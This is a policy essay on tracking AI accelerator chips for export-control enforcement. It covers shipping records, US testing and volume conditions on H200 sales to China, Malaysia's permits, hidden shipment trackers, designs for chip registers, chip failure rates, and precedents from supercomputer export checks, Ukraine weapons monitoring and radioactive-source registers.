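Avellar and Grunewald give the rating mainly because people can forge documents and companies can hide who owns them. Resale also limits how far a checker can follow the papers, since tracing every transaction would involve many small firms in many countries. They would therefore confine the check mostly to direct sales by American companies and their overseas subsidiaries. That makes the job manageable but leaves out the resellers, who are involved in many of the known diversions.

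Another weakness is that many of the papers come from the same two firms. In the example, the server maker supplies the figures for the licence application, the invoice and the export filing. If all three list ten racks, that shows only that the server maker is consistent. The buyer similarly controls the import entry and the inventory log. The airline is the most independent source, because it handles the crates and has no stake in the sale, but it knows only their number and weight. A checker with limited time should compare papers from different firms, starting with the airline's.

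I think the low rating is fair if the aim is to catch a careful smuggler, but the papers also provide the list that an inspector takes to the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald make this point when they discuss on-site inspections, which they rate "High". That rating depends partly on the quality of the records.

### Testing and volume limits on sales to China

The United States already requires an independent company to examine one class of chip shipments. Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips to China. It now reviews these sales case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions (Federal Register, 2026), two of which involve checking or counting chips.

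A testing laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in any party to the sale beyond its fee. It checks that the chips' capabilities, including processing performance and memory, do not exceed those stated in the licence application. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

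The laboratory may test a representative sample that it picks from the batch, and its certificate covers what the chips can do. It doesn't have to count the chips, so the test wouldn't reveal that an exporter had declared 720 H200s and packed 800. The conditions also don't require anyone to record serial numbers. This looks like a missed opportunity, since the laboratory is independent, deals with every shipment just before export, and could scan the serial numbers with little extra work.

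The second condition limits volume. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total TPP of the same product shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted from when it first went on sale there. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, they would total about 6.33 billion TPP, and the limit for China and Macau would be half that, or 200,000 H200s. Because the rule compares shipments of the same model, counting chips would give the same limit.

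BIS needs two running totals to apply this limit, and the exporter provides both. The exporter must state in its application how many units have gone to commercial customers in the United States and include evidence for the 50% calculation. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of applicants' certifications by any method it considers appropriate. A server maker applying to export H200s would presumably need Nvidia's sales figures as well as its own, because other companies sell the same chip.

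Customs records could provide a partial check on those totals. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country, go through testing and leave again. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains that a 25% tariff applies to imports of these chips, with exemptions for several domestic uses, including data centres. Importers claim the exemptions under separate tariff codes, so officials could in principle compare the chips that entered for domestic use with the sales Nvidia reports to American customers. However, importers would have a reason to claim an exemption falsely, since it saves $6,250 on a $25,000 chip.

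The trade these conditions cover has since shrunk. On 17 November, Nvidia's Colette Kress told analysts that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Kress gave no reason, and Nvidia hasn't said whether the halt is permanent.

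Chinese import restrictions had already held up many of Nvidia's H200 chips. *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026) cites a Reuters report that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an American export record might not show whether a chip is in a Hong Kong warehouse or running in Beijing.

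The reported figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, so most of the 600,000 would have to come from earlier quarters or from stock that Nvidia hadn't yet booked as sales. If Nvidia exported all of them under the January rule, American customers must have received at least 1.2 million H200s under its 50% limit. That may be true, but nobody outside Nvidia and the government can check it. A published count from the testing laboratories would help settle the question.

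### Malaysia's permit and the missing inventory logs

The January rule doesn't help with the ten racks in Johor because they were never supposed to go to China. The border is the last place to record the tenth rack before it leaves Malaysia. In July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, would need a strategic trade permit. The ministry cited a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act that requires at least 30 days' notice for goods not on the Act's control list.

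The permit gives Malaysian officials a record of legal departures, which they could subtract from arrivals to estimate how many chips should still be in the country. Officers could also seize a rack leaving without a permit, as they could under a compulsory export notice. To find a rack that a smuggler has described as an ordinary computer, they would have to open the crate or know what an accelerator rack weighs.

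Malaysia also plans to collect information from data centres. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the trade minister said in November that they would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Comparing the two makes sense because electricity use is harder to fake than a log entry, especially if the power company supplies the figure.

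But comparing a data centre's power use with its declared chips is only useful for finding large gaps. By GIGABYTE's figures for its containers, a 72-chip rack draws between 140 and 280 kilowatts, so ten racks could draw between 1.4 and 2.8 megawatts. One missing rack would lower that by a tenth, which is less than the difference between models and probably less than the difference between a busy week and a quiet one. But if the data centre declared 720 chips and used almost no power, officials would have a good reason to visit.

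Until November 2026, the United States let foreign data centres apply to become validated end users, which could receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each export. In return, these users had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The new rule abolished the scheme for data centres, as Holland & Knight also report, but a general programme for validated end users remains.

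The monthly reports introduced by the same rule record transactions rather than stock, so they don't replace those logs. Suppose an American company's data centre in Johor received ten racks in March and lost one in May. The March report would remain a correct record of ten racks delivered, and no later report would show the loss unless whoever took the rack reported moving it. An accurate inventory log at the end of June would show nine. A dishonest operator could still write ten, but that would be a false statement that BIS could check by counting the racks.

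BIS could attach the same duty to the licences it now requires for Malaysia. It would need to require operators to list serial numbers in the log and record the date and reason for every removal. This would be a smaller change than creating a new international register, and the operators most likely to object are those most dependent on American chips.

### Trackers in the packaging

US authorities have also tracked some shipments without relying on paperwork. In August 2025 Reuters reported that they had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. According to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025), a summary of the report, the shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers. The trackers were usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Some were as large as a smartphone, and some shipments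 carried several.

Too little else is public to tell how well the method works. Reuters found one case from 2024 but couldn't establish how long the programme had been running, and its sources didn't identify the shipping routes. Crouse's account doesn't include the total number of trackers or any resulting arrests or recovered chips. BIS, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and Homeland Security Investigations, which may have been involved, all declined to comment.

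The purpose was to build cases against particular suspects, and trackers are better suited to that than to counting. Suppose, for illustration, that officials put trackers in one out of every 50 shipments, chosen at random. A smuggler who diverted 20 shipments would have about a one in three chance of taking at least one tracker. One tracker could be enough to expose the smuggler's route, but it would provide no direct information about the other 19 shipments.

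A tracker in the packaging can locate the servers only until they are unpacked. When staff in Johor unpack the ten racks, the trackers go with the crates to a recycler or a rubbish tip. If the company sells the tenth rack a month later, the tracker won't show the move. A smuggler who expects trackers can also move the servers into new boxes at the first warehouse and send the old crates on to the declared address, so the delivery would look normal to anyone watching the signal.

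A tracker inside the server stays with it if the box is changed, but someone could still take out the accelerators and leave the tracker behind in the chassis. The tracker also needs a battery or a power supply, and its signal has to get through a metal case. A smuggler who searches the server may find it, particularly if it is the size of a phone.

Trackers cover a period that other location checks miss. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip can't respond to a location check over the network until someone has installed and connected it. The ten racks are switched off between the factory in Texas and the data hall in Johor, so the choice is between trusting the shipping papers and putting a tracker in the crate.

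## Keeping the account when chips are resold, moved or broken up

The ten racks in Johor may still be running long after everyone has filed away the shipping papers. A chip stays in the account until somebody destroys it, and until then the register has to record when its owner sells it, rents it out, sends it abroad or takes it out of its server. Grain accounts don't have this problem, because once people have eaten the wheat, hardly anyone needs to know who owned it, and old mistakes in the records stop mattering.

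### A stock that nobody eats

For a register that covers one country, the stock equation is:

closing stock = opening stock + arrivals − departures − chips destroyed

This has the same form as the material balance for uranium. A sale between two companies in the same country doesn't change the national total, because one company gains what the other loses. The total can therefore be correct even if the register lists the wrong holder for thousands of chips.

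Suppose 20,000 chips arrive each year for five years, and none leave or break. Each year, owners resell 5% of the year-end stock, and one resale in ten goes unreported.

| Year | Stock at year end | Resales | Unreported | Wrong holders so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 600 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 1,000 |
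| 5 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 1,500 |

If no chip is sold twice and nobody corrects the register, it will list the wrong holder for 1,500 of the 100,000 chips. Yearly arrivals stayed the same, but new errors per year grew fivefold because owners can resell any chip in the stock, not only the new ones. If arrivals stopped after the fifth year, the register would still gain 500 errors a year.

Later sales would correct some of these errors. If company A sells to B without reporting it, and B later reports a sale to C, the register still lists A as the holder and can reject the entry until somebody explains the gap. But a smuggler won't report the next sale. These corrections would remove many of the honest errors and leave the deliberate ones, so an error rate of 1.5% could be more serious than it sounds.

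### The entry each event needs

| Event | What the record should show afterwards | Who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | The new holder, the location and the date | Seller and buyer |
| Lease | The same owner, plus the lessee, the location and the end date | Owner and lessee |
| Re-export | The new country, the licence number and any new holder | Exporter and recipient |
| Removal from a server | The chip in storage or in another server, and one chip fewer in the old server | Data centre |
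| Repair | The same owner, with the chip at the repair firm until a stated date | Data centre and repair firm |
| Replacement | The old chip's destination and the new chip's number | Data centre and supplier |
| Bankruptcy | The administrator as the party responsible | Administrator |
| Scrapping | The date, the method and who destroyed the chip | Owner and recycler |

Both parties need to confirm a resale, because a seller who reports alone could name a company that never bought the chips. The register should list the seller as the holder until the buyer confirms. A data centre could also prove that each chip arrived by having the chip sign a message with its attestation key. Most resellers couldn't do this because they would have to unpack and install every chip.

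In a lease, the owner and the holder are different companies, so the register needs a field for each. Otherwise a leased server looks stolen when an inspector doesn't find it at its owner's site.

Re-exports around the end of a year can cause mismatches between two national registers, as they do for chemicals. The exporter should stay responsible for the chip, and the register should list it as in transit, until the recipient confirms its arrival.

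Replacements are easy to misrecord because they involve two chips. If a supplier swaps a faulty accelerator for a new one under warranty and the data centre records only the new one's arrival, the register shows nine accelerators in an eight-accelerator server. If the supplier then refurbishes the old accelerator and sells it in another country, it looks like a smuggled chip.

Records that follow individual chips through repairs already exist. *Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) uses maintenance logs from Titan, an American supercomputer, that recorded each GPU's installation, failure and removal by serial number and position. Before using the logs, the researchers had to resolve overlapping entries that placed two GPUs in the same position at once. Some GPUs also appeared more than once because staff had moved them and reused them as spares. Titan belonged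 to a single laboratory with no obvious reason to hide a chip, so records from thousands of companies would probably be messier.

When a data centre company goes bankrupt, the staff who kept its inventory may leave, and creditors will want a quick sale. The court-appointed administrator should count the chips before selling any and take over the duty to report. A lender that seizes chips pledged as security for a loan should do the same. Otherwise the register may still list a holder that no longer exists.

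Scrapping is the only event that permanently removes a chip from the account, so owners may be tempted to fake it. An owner could report 300 chips as destroyed and then sell them. The recycler should confirm each serial number, and the register should mark the record as closed instead of deleting it. If a "destroyed" chip turned up later, investigators would know who had signed for its destruction. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a paper on how governments could check rules about large training runs, Shavit (2023) suggests an investigation whenever one owner loses or destroys a large number of chips. To know what counts as a large number, officials need to know how often chips fail.

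### How often chips fail and how long they last

Chips rarely fail badly enough to need replacing. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) examined 1,056 GPUs in Delta, another American supercomputer. Technicians replaced four A100s over 895 days because they wouldn't start, and two H100s over 146 days because of memory faults. The GPUs ran for a combined 11.7 million hours, or about 1,340 years, so about 0.45% were replaced per year. With only six replacements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%.

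Some published failure rates are much higher because they count interruptions. According to TrendForce, Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 148 GPU failures and 72 memory failures in 54 days, a rate of about 9% a year. But a restart often fixes the problem. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports 58 incidents in a year with 128 second-hand V100s, Nvidia's generation before the A100. Fifty of them needed no new hardware, and the other eight included only one failed GPU.

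Older chips did worse. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of Titan's GPUs over nearly seven years, during which 1,127 lost their connection to the computer and 3,093 had a serious memory error. Together, these make up about 22% of the GPUs, or roughly 3% a year. Both faults also occurred on Delta, where a reset usually fixed them, so Titan's figures may not be a good guide to how many modern chips need replacing.

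At 0.45% a year, the hypothetical register of 100,000 chips would record 450 replacements in a year, compared with 5,000 resales. An owner of 10,000 chips could be expected to report about 45 dead ones in that time and would need to explain a report of 1,000, though the reason might be an upgrade.

Most chips probably leave service because better ones are available, and even then they often move to easier work. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that GPUs in Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, are used intensively for five to six years and then in less demanding roles for several more, and it assumes a total life of ten years. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also predicts that older chips will keep some of their value by moving to less demanding tasks.

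According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*, the three largest cloud companies spread the cost of servers over six years. SiliconANGLE expects this period to fall to five years as Nvidia releases new models faster, but rejects the idea that GPUs last only two or three. These are accounting periods, and a chip can keep working after its book value reaches zero. The blogger Goedecke cites a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired an A100 server, although the A100 dates from 2020. Amazon rents out those servers, so it has an interest in saying they last.

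The longer chips last, the more of them the account has to cover. If 20,000 chips arrive every year and each lasts five years, the stock levels off at 100,000. If each lasts ten years, the stock levels off at 200,000. With 5% of the stock resold each year, the longer service life raises the number of resales to record from 5,000 a year to 10,000.

Eventually a chip is worth too little to justify the effort of tracking it. By March 2026 a used V100 cost $60 and a used A100 $1,900, according to *DumpsterCluster*. Few owners would bother to report the sale of a $60 chip, and whoever keeps the register would be tempted to drop old models.

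But old chips can still matter in large numbers. At $60 each, 128 V100s would cost about $7,700. With at least 16 gigabytes of memory each, they would have at least 2,048 gigabytes in total, well above the 1,280 that Scher and colleagues would allow in an unmonitored cluster. If all 128 were the faster version, they would also slightly exceed the computing limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A reasonable compromise would be to stop tracking single old chips but still require a report when someone sells or buys them in bulk.

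### What is left of a lot number

Suppose the ten racks for Johor had travelled as one lot of 720 accelerators. Three years later, six racks are still there, three belong to a company in Jakarta, and a dealer has broken up the last one and sold its trays to four laboratories. The lot no longer has a single location, and the lot number no longer identifies who has the chips. It can still be used to trace where they came from, which helps with a recall or an investigation of the original sale.

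Repairs have a similar effect on racks that nobody sells. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year and failures are independent, the chance that a rack still has all 72 of its original accelerators after five years is:

0.9955³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.20

The chance that a 72-chip rack still has all its original chips after five years is the chance that one chip goes a year without being replaced, raised to the power of 360 (72 chips times five years). Only about one rack in five would still match its original packing list. That share would be about half if 0.2% of chips were replaced each year, and about one in 40 if 1% were. An official who counted racks would still get roughly the right number of chips but couldn't rely on the old list to identify them.

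The chip should therefore be the permanent entry in the register, with its lot, rack and server as details that can change.

### Customers who never touch the chip

The Johor company could also keep all ten racks and rent them to a firm in Shanghai, whose engineers would use them over the internet. The register would have the right serial numbers, holder and location, and an inspector would find every chip in its place. If the register was meant to show who could train a large model, it would fail, because it would not record that the Shanghai firm had use of the chips.

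The American limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies also makes this a legal question. To help enforce it, the register would need to record each customer, the amount of computing power and the dates. A long contract for a thousand chips would be easy to enter, but many users need a chip for only a couple of hours. People submitted more than 1.4 million jobs to Delta's GPUs in the 895 days covered by *Story of Two GPUs*, or about 1,600 a day. Recording each one would create far too many entries for a system with 1,056 GPUs.

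Large jobs were rare. Roughly 70% of the jobs ran on a single GPU, and only 988 used more than 64. Recording only jobs above 64 GPUs would have cut the entries from over a million to fewer than a thousand. Delta is a shared research machine, so commercial clouds may have a different mix of job sizes. A customer could also evade the threshold by splitting a large project into small jobs, so the provider would have to add up each customer's use over a month or so.

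Only the provider would report, since a customer trying to avoid attention wouldn't confirm the entry. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies supply to their customers. They rate this "Medium" for effectiveness, higher than shipping documents, but the audits require access to some of the companies' most sensitive commercial information.

### Who reports, and who answers for a missing chip

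The published designs differ mainly in whom they make responsible for reporting. Shavit wants a directory that all the governments involved can trust. Every company that handles a wafer or die would pass it on securely until the finished chip reached its final owner. The directory would record that owner's name with the chip's identifier. Owners would report resales and damage, and inspectors would check a random sample. Shavit expects data centre operators to buy most chips and to be good at tracking them, so he would exempt individual buyers as long as they remain a small share.

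Another proposal gives the job to an international non-profit body. Manufacturers would register each new chip, and buyers and sellers would report each transfer within about seven days. The body would also record rentals, losses and thefts. Small, low-risk buyers could drop out of the system, but a larger company that later bought their chips would have to register them again.

Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, assessed a purely American chip register before the 2024 presidential election. BIS would run it, chip companies would register the chips they made, and owners would report transfers.

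Any of these registers could be paired with a rule that makes the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. Shavit applies this rule to wafers and dies that disappear before they become finished chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start with unique identifiers and a registry for the best chips, then add a chain of custody and random audits. He also includes the last-holder rule, which he credits to Cheng.

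| Design | Who reports | What triggers a report | Who may read it | Chips sold before it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's directory | Factories and handlers, then owners | Handover to the final owner, resale or damage | Governments checking compliance, through a body they trust | Inspectors could find them in data centres |
| Non-profit register | Manufacturers, then buyers and sellers | Manufacture, sale, rental, destruction, loss or theft | The public, by default | Could enter when a larger company buys them |
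| US register | Chip companies, then owners | Manufacture and transfer | BIS | Could enter at the next transfer |
| Last-holder rule | Whoever wants to pass on responsibility | Any transfer | Depends on the register | Need a recorded holder first |

The last-holder rule would give sellers a reason to report sales, because a seller that didn't report one would remain responsible for the chips. Under present US law, a company usually isn't responsible for what a reseller does without its knowledge. Honest companies would want sales recorded quickly under the rule, which might lower the share of resales that go unreported from the one in ten assumed in the hypothetical.

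The rule would do much less against a shell company, because a smuggler could sell the chips, leave the shell company as the last recorded holder and then close the company. Checking who really owns a buyer before accepting it as the new holder would help. The rule also needs a defence for genuine theft. Because a smuggler could abuse that defence, it should require a prompt report and an investigation of large losses.

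The non-profit proposal adds a deposit of perhaps 5% of a chip's price, repaid to the current holder in five yearly instalments. On a $30,000 chip, that would be $1,500, or $300 a year. An honest company with 10,000 chips could collect $3 million a year, which is a good reason to keep accurate records. But smugglers have sold chips in China for around $15,000 more than the manufacturer's price, so they could forfeit the whole deposit and still make money. The deposit would mainly make honest owners more careful, and officials could then use unclaimed instalments to find suspicious chips.

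### Finding the chips already sold

A register that started with new chips would miss the millions already delivered. A duty that applies only when someone makes or sells a chip doesn't cover old chips that stay in their data centres, or chips that a company makes for itself. Google and Amazon, for example, rent out much of the capacity of their own chips instead of selling the hardware.

A duty to report possession would cover both. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald under which owners would report possession, transfer and decommissioning. Scher and Thiergart also propose that owners or data centre operators register their chips and the chips' locations. They suggest a register of data centres too, perhaps those drawing more than 1 megawatt, which is about what 1,000 H100s need. Officials could use that register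 to decide where to ask about old chips.

Officials could start with the manufacturers' sales records. Suppose these show that 100,000 chips went to buyers in one country, and owners there declare 92,000. The other 8,000 would include chips that owners had scrapped or resold abroad, as well as hidden and smuggled ones. The sales records would at least give officials each chip's serial number and first buyer.

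Holding that buyer responsible under the last-holder rule would be unfair, since the buyer may have sold the chip legally years before anyone required a report. The rule should apply only from the day an owner registers the chip. Officials could still ask the buyer where the chip went.

Scher and colleagues go much further in MIRI's draft treaty. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, but would have to house them in monitored facilities. Governments could convert existing data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents into such facilities if they could secure them well enough. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into a manageable number of shared sites. This would enrol old chips more reliably than having owners fill in a form, but it would mean moving a great deal of working hardware.

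Scher and Thiergart rate an ownership register as highly feasible in less than a year. That seems reasonable for the database and for large companies that cooperate, but optimistic for the whole existing stock, because owners of smuggled chips won't come forward.

### Cost and commercial secrets

The paperwork should be cheap. If 100,000 chips involve 5,000 resales and 450 replacements a year, and both parties to each event spend ten minutes on it, the total is about 1,800 hours. That is roughly one full-time job for chips worth about $3 billion when new. Selling chips by the server or rack would reduce the work further, because one scan could cover many chips. Inspections and investigations would cost far more.

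Convergence Analysis expected registration at manufacture to be simple because the US government would have to deal with only two or three companies. It put the combined market share of Nvidia and AMD above 95%. But by the last quarter of 2025, the two companies supplied about 71% of the new computing power from the five largest suppliers, and most of the rest came from Google and Amazon. The government would still have to deal with only a few companies, though these would now have to include those that use their own chips.

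Tracking later sales would be harder. Convergence Analysis found that the United States had no precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a sale between them. To do this, it would have to expand its rules on foreign-made products and threaten to cut off companies that refused, which American allies would probably resent. BIS would also need more money. Avellar and Grunewald report that the government requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and they think even this wouldn't be enough.

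Companies can reasonably object that a public register would show competitors how much computing power they have and when they are expanding. Even if the register left out addresses, a thief might combine transfer dates with flight or shipping data to find a valuable delivery. A public register would make false entries easier to spot, but most of that benefit doesn't require publishing each company's full inventory.

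A more limited system could let a buyer of used chips enter a serial number and learn only whether the seller is the recorded holder. Regulators would see the full record, including the ownership history. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for a register that keeps this history from manufacture onwards. The public could see national totals after a delay.

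The register would raise fewer privacy concerns if it left out ordinary buyers, so *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) suggests limiting it to certain chips, or to large volumes of them. But shell companies could abuse a volume limit in the same way they can abuse the American low-volume exception.

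## What tracking of other durable goods has achieved

None of these chip registers exists yet, so the best evidence on how one might work comes from other goods that last for years and change hands. Governments have tried to track fast computers, weapons, radioactive sources and machine tools, with very mixed results.

### A visit to every fast computer

The closest precedent is an American law of November 1997. Since 1996, US companies could sell fairly fast computers without a licence to countries such as China, Russia and India if they judged that the buyer was a civilian. A Russian nuclear weapons centre then obtained 16 IBM computers, and a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military institute. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2003), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, report that the Sun computer was back in the United States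 within the year. Russia agreed to move the IBM machines to a commercial computing centre after two years of negotiation.

Congress responded with requirements for exporting computers above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to about 50 countries of concern. Sellers had to notify the Commerce Department, and they needed a licence if any reviewing agency objected within ten days. Commerce had to visit each computer after delivery. *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, as published by Counsel Stack, also required a yearly report to Congress that listed each export and explained each missed visit.

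GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), by the audit agency of Congress, gives the results for the first year.

| Destination | Computers exported | Computers visited | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| United Arab Emirates | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Others | 35 | 9 | 26% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China allowed no visits until June 1998, by which time 105 of its 191 computers had already left the United States. Another 82 left later, but inspectors couldn't visit them because they were sold without the Chinese end-user certificate that the two governments' new arrangement required. American regulations didn't make exporters get that certificate until February 1999.

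Even with the certificate, China kept control of the visits. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), GAO testimony to a Senate committee, lists China's conditions. A Chinese ministry would carry out each visit, and American officials could attend only if invited. Nobody could visit a computer more than six months after it arrived, so a buyer who wanted to pass it to the army could wait until then.

### What the visits could establish

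Commerce told officials making the visits to record each computer's serial number and location, ask who could use it remotely, and check whether anyone had upgraded it and whether the security looked too strict for an ordinary business. All 104 completed visits had favourable results. Another check, still open when Commerce reported to Congress, found that two computers sent to a distributor had apparently been resold to a military user.

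Checks on computers couldn't establish what the machines were used for. Energy Department officials told the GAO that this was easy to hide. Johnson explained that finding out would have meant examining data inside the machine, which would be costly and intrusive and would need experts.

The notices before export probably achieved more, because agencies could object while the computers were still in the United States. Between February 1998 and March 1999, agencies reviewed 938 notices and demanded a licence for 101. Commerce approved 16 of those licences, refused 6 and returned 79 applications without a decision, which also blocked the sale. The 85 applications that weren't approved can't all be counted as prevented diversions, because some buyers had cancelled their orders and some exporters switched to computers just under 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence.

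### Ordinary computers pass the threshold

The law became less effective because a 2,000-MTOPS computer soon stopped being fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security, then called the Bureau of Export Administration, said in a press release, *Commerce Report* (1999), that technology had already overtaken the threshold. Exports to the countries the law covered had risen from 279 computers to 390 in about a year. More than half of the computers officials visited belonged to utilities, communications companies and financial firms. The bureau complained that it had to visit every site, even if the buyer was harmless or officials had been there many times before. The GAO was less sympathetic, because Commerce couldn't name any other check that the visits had displaced.

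By 2001, most new desktop computers ran at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. Under the original wording, an official would have had to travel to inspect machines sold in ordinary shops. Meanwhile, the government had been raising the performance level above which a civilian buyer in a country of concern needed a licence.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
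| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in six years. In October 1999 Congress also let the threshold for visits rise with the threshold for notices, which reached 12,500 MTOPS in August 2000. Even so, Commerce had a backlog of about 700 inspections in January 2002, including some of computers that were by then too slow to be worth controlling.

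The government raised the threshold because it thought the slower computers were too common to control, not because they had become harmless. Johnson pointed out that engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, about as fast as a good desktop of 2001. Buyers could also get around the threshold by linking several cheap machines below it into one powerful cluster.

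A chip register with a fixed performance threshold could go the same way. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, slightly more than the A100's 4,992. A threshold low enough to cover A100s would therefore require gamers to register too, unless the law exempted them. A higher threshold would leave out old accelerators that still work as well as ever in large groups.

Requiring a visit to every machine was unusual, and Commerce now chooses which exports to check. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) reports that between 2000 and 2002 Commerce checked 428 of the 7,680 licences it had approved for countries of concern, or 6%. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of the conditions attached to their licence, so the others may not have known them. For 2020 to 2024, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's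 Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports 642 planned checks, 23 of which never took place, against 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong.

### Serial numbers in a war

The United States uses serial numbers to track some of the weapons it gives to other countries. It tracks items that are particularly sensitive or easy to divert, such as Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices. American staff are supposed to first inventory a weapon within 90 days of its arrival.

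The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that in June 2023, inventories in Ukraine were overdue for more than $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of tracked weapons, or 59% by value. That share had fallen by 27 percentage points since February. The overdue weapons weren't necessarily missing, and the evaluation didn't examine whether anyone had diverted weapons.

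Most of the reasons the tracking of weapons fell short had little to do with the numbering. According to Defense One's *More than $1 billion in high-tech military aid sent to Ukraine* (2024), one location had only one inspector for several logistics hubs, and inspectors couldn't follow the weapons to the front line. The Defense Department had no procedure for tracking weapons this way in a hostile environment until December 2022, ten months after the invasion.

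Some of the other problems could also arise in a chip register. The database was inaccurate, and the Inspector General recommended that the Army and Air Force supply lists of serial numbers before shipping. Other countries were also passing American-made weapons to Ukraine, and the Defense Department didn't always learn of these transfers in time. Ukraine was supposed to report weapons that it had fired or lost, but American staff didn't enforce this. If nobody reports that a missile has been fired, it stays on the list and looks overdue, as would a scrapped chip that its owner forgot to report.

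Later reports found better compliance. *12% of US Aid to Ukraine 'Delinquent or Unaccounted For'* (2024), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the Inspector General's figure that 88% of items met the requirements by spring 2024. The 12% in the headline refers to the specially monitored weapons, not to all American aid. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (December 2024) found "significant improvements". Serial-number tracking can apparently improve after a bad start, even during a war, if the recipient cooperates. Ukraine had good reason to cooperate because it wanted more weapons.

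### Radioactive sources reported by the next day

Hospitals and factories use sealed capsules of radioactive material, called sources, for tasks such as treating cancer and looking for cracks in steel. The more dangerous sources could injure or kill people if stolen. In 2006 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a national register for them. Manufacturers must give every tracked source a unique serial number (Federal Register, 2006).

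Companies must report when they make, transfer, receive, take apart or dispose of a source. The deadline is the close of the next business day, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. One report can cover several sources, and companies can file it online, by fax or by post. Because the sender and the receiver both report, a source that leaves one company without reaching another should stand out within days. A disposal report includes the date, the method and the number of the source's container, which provides some evidence that the source was destroyed or buried.

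Each January, every company compares the sources it holds with its entries in the register. If it has 11 sources and the register lists 12, it has to work out why. It may have sold one and forgotten to report the sale. Utah's version of the rule, in Justia's *Utah Administrative Code*, gives the company five business days after discovering the mistake to file the missing report. If the company can't explain the gap, it has lost a dangerous object and has to deal with the regulator.

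The paperwork takes little time. The NRC estimates that 977 respondents submit 17,825 responses a year, which take a total of 2,181 hours, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Asks*. That is about seven minutes per response and a little over two hours a year for the average respondent.

These numbers show that the system is cheap to use, but not that it is accurate. A company that wanted to hide a sale could leave the source on its January list, so the reconciliation mainly catches honest mistakes. But most holders have little to gain from cheating. They need a licence to have the material, and a source sold to an unlicensed buyer could hurt someone and lead investigators back to the seller.

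Radioactive sources also become less dangerous with age. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity in a little over five years, so the regulator can eventually stop tracking an old source without much risk. An old AI chip, however, is slower only in comparison with newer ones.

### Machine tools that stop when moved

Some computer-controlled milling machines can make parts for weapons as well as for cars, and at least one manufacturer has built machines that lock themselves when moved. The clearest public description is a second-hand account in *High precision machines cannot move without the permission of the manufacturer* (2017), a blog post about a discussion on a machinists' forum. It describes a company that bought eight Mori mills, which stopped working after the company moved them to another of its plants. The manufacturer reportedly said that American law now required this.

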